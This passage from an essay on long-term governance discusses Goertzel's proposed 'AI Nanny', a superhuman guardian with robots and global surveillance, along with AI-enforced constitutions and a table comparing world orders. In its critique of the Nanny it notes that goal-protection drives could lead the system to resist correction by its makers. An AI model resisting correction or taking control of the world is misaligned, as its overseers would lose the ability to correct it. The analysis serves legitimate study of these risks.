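An AI system could enforce limits that human officials would be tempted to ignore. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposes an AI somewhat more intelligent than humans that would protect the world from dangerous technology. It would control a large force of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. It would be built to postpone the Singularity, a period of runaway change driven by superhuman AI, until people had worked out how to make it go well.

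Goertzel, an AI researcher, would build limits into the system's goals:

- It must hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It must be strongly reluctant to change its original goals or to increase its own intelligence rapidly.
- It must be strongly reluctant to do anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.
- It must prevent technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals.
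- It must listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

This system is a ruler with a short constitution whose terms are open to interpretation. "Rapidly", for example, doesn't specify a rate. If intelligence could be measured on a numerical scale, growth of 1 per cent a year would make the system about seven times as intelligent after 200 years, and growth of 3 per cent would make it about 370 times as intelligent. The handover also conflicts with the duty to prevent threatening technologies, because someone has to build the more intelligent successor before the deadline, but until then the system must prevent any more intelligent AI.

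Goertzel responds to the worry that the system would misread its goals by saying it would have to remain open to correction. He admits that it could misread that instruction too, and that the plan carries risks, but thinks the alternatives may be worse. He also argues that the system would have no reason to become selfish, because the idea that power corrupts describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general.

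Goertzel's reply to Omohundro's work on the drives of AI systems is less convincing. He says Omohundro's arguments apply mainly to AIs that compete with others of similar power. But an agent can have reason to protect its goals and gather resources even without competitors. Protecting its goals could keep the Nanny within its original limits, including the deadline, but it could also lead the Nanny to resist correction if its makers had specified a limit badly.

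The proposal also assumes that such a system would be much easier to build than an AI that keeps friendly goals as it improves itself, which may not be true. The Nanny must recognise every dangerous project without harming the people it protects, and specifying that could be almost as hard as specifying good goals for a more ambitious AI. Goertzel's later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a version that prevents the Singularity forever instead of only delaying it.

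### Fixing an outcome or fixing a procedure

If the major powers agreed on global institutions, a route described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they could leave decisions to people and use AI only to interpret and enforce a world constitution. If *AGI and Lock-in* is right, such an order could last for millions of years. *AGI and Lock-in* also points out that an institution could be stable against everything except the decisions of particular people.

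An army of loyal AI systems might raise the penalty for discarding the constitution from 7 to 1,000, so the president could only amend it or obey. A rigid constitution would then no longer be fragile, but people couldn't escape a bad one. Today, the only remedy for an unworkable constitution is sometimes to replace it unlawfully.

What the AI protects therefore matters very much. It could protect an outcome, such as a state religion or a permanent ban on nuclear weapons, or a procedure, such as a rule that people may change any law by a two-thirds vote. If it protected a procedure, the order could last for a million years while its laws and values changed completely. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that such stability could be good if it left room for democratic voting or moral reflection, but warns that some of the same methods could lock in more specific values.

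Thomas Jefferson would probably have preferred fixing a procedure to fixing an outcome. He thought the dead should not rule the living and that constitutions should expire frequently, according to the Illinois News Bureau. A procedure can let each generation change its constitution and still prevent hasty decisions. The Local reports that Norwegian legislators must propose a constitutional amendment shortly after one general election and can vote on it only after the next. If a rash majority had an independent 5 per cent chance of winning each election, it would win two in a row only 0.25 per cent of the time, but the delay helps much less if the same mood lasts for a decade.

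But a completely open procedure can abolish itself. In March 1933, the German parliament used the constitution's amendment procedure to give Hitler's government the power to make laws alone. The vote wasn't free, since the government had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies and armed Nazis surrounded the chamber. An AI guardian could have refused to recognise the vote, but only if it had a standard for what counts as a free one. Protecting a procedure therefore means fixing some outcomes as well, such as the freedom to oppose the government. It also means deciding who may vote, which would become difficult again if digital people could be copied. If AI systems make that decision, their interpretation of the rules could drift even while the text stays the same.

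### Five forms compared

The table compares how vulnerable five possible orders would be to factions, succession, value drift, decay and secession. The ratings are relative judgements, not probabilities. The ratings for the two AI forms assume that engineers have largely solved alignment.

| Form | Factions | Succession | Value drift | Decay | Secession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | High: insiders can seize power | High: heirs are dangerous to name or to leave unnamed | High: each ruler can change course | Medium: it can stagnate until it can't pay its troops | Medium: force works only within reach |
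| World federation | Medium: rivals can compete by voting, but may control armed force | Low: elections supply successors | Medium: voters can change its aims | Medium: provinces can test policies, but not the centre | High: members already have governments |
| Single AI | Low: but a shared fault could turn every copy | Low: but it must be able to check its successor | Medium: one error could spread everywhere | Low: while it can repair its machines | Low on Earth, high between stars |
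| AI-enforced constitution | Medium: factions may fight over who can instruct the AI | Low: officials change under fixed rules | Medium: interpretation can drift | Medium: a rigid text may stop fitting the world | Low on Earth, high between stars |
| Code enforced by all | Medium: followers may split over its meaning | Very low: it has no ruler to replace | Medium: followers may reinterpret it together | High: enforcers may disappear when violations are rare | High: if a region can supply itself |
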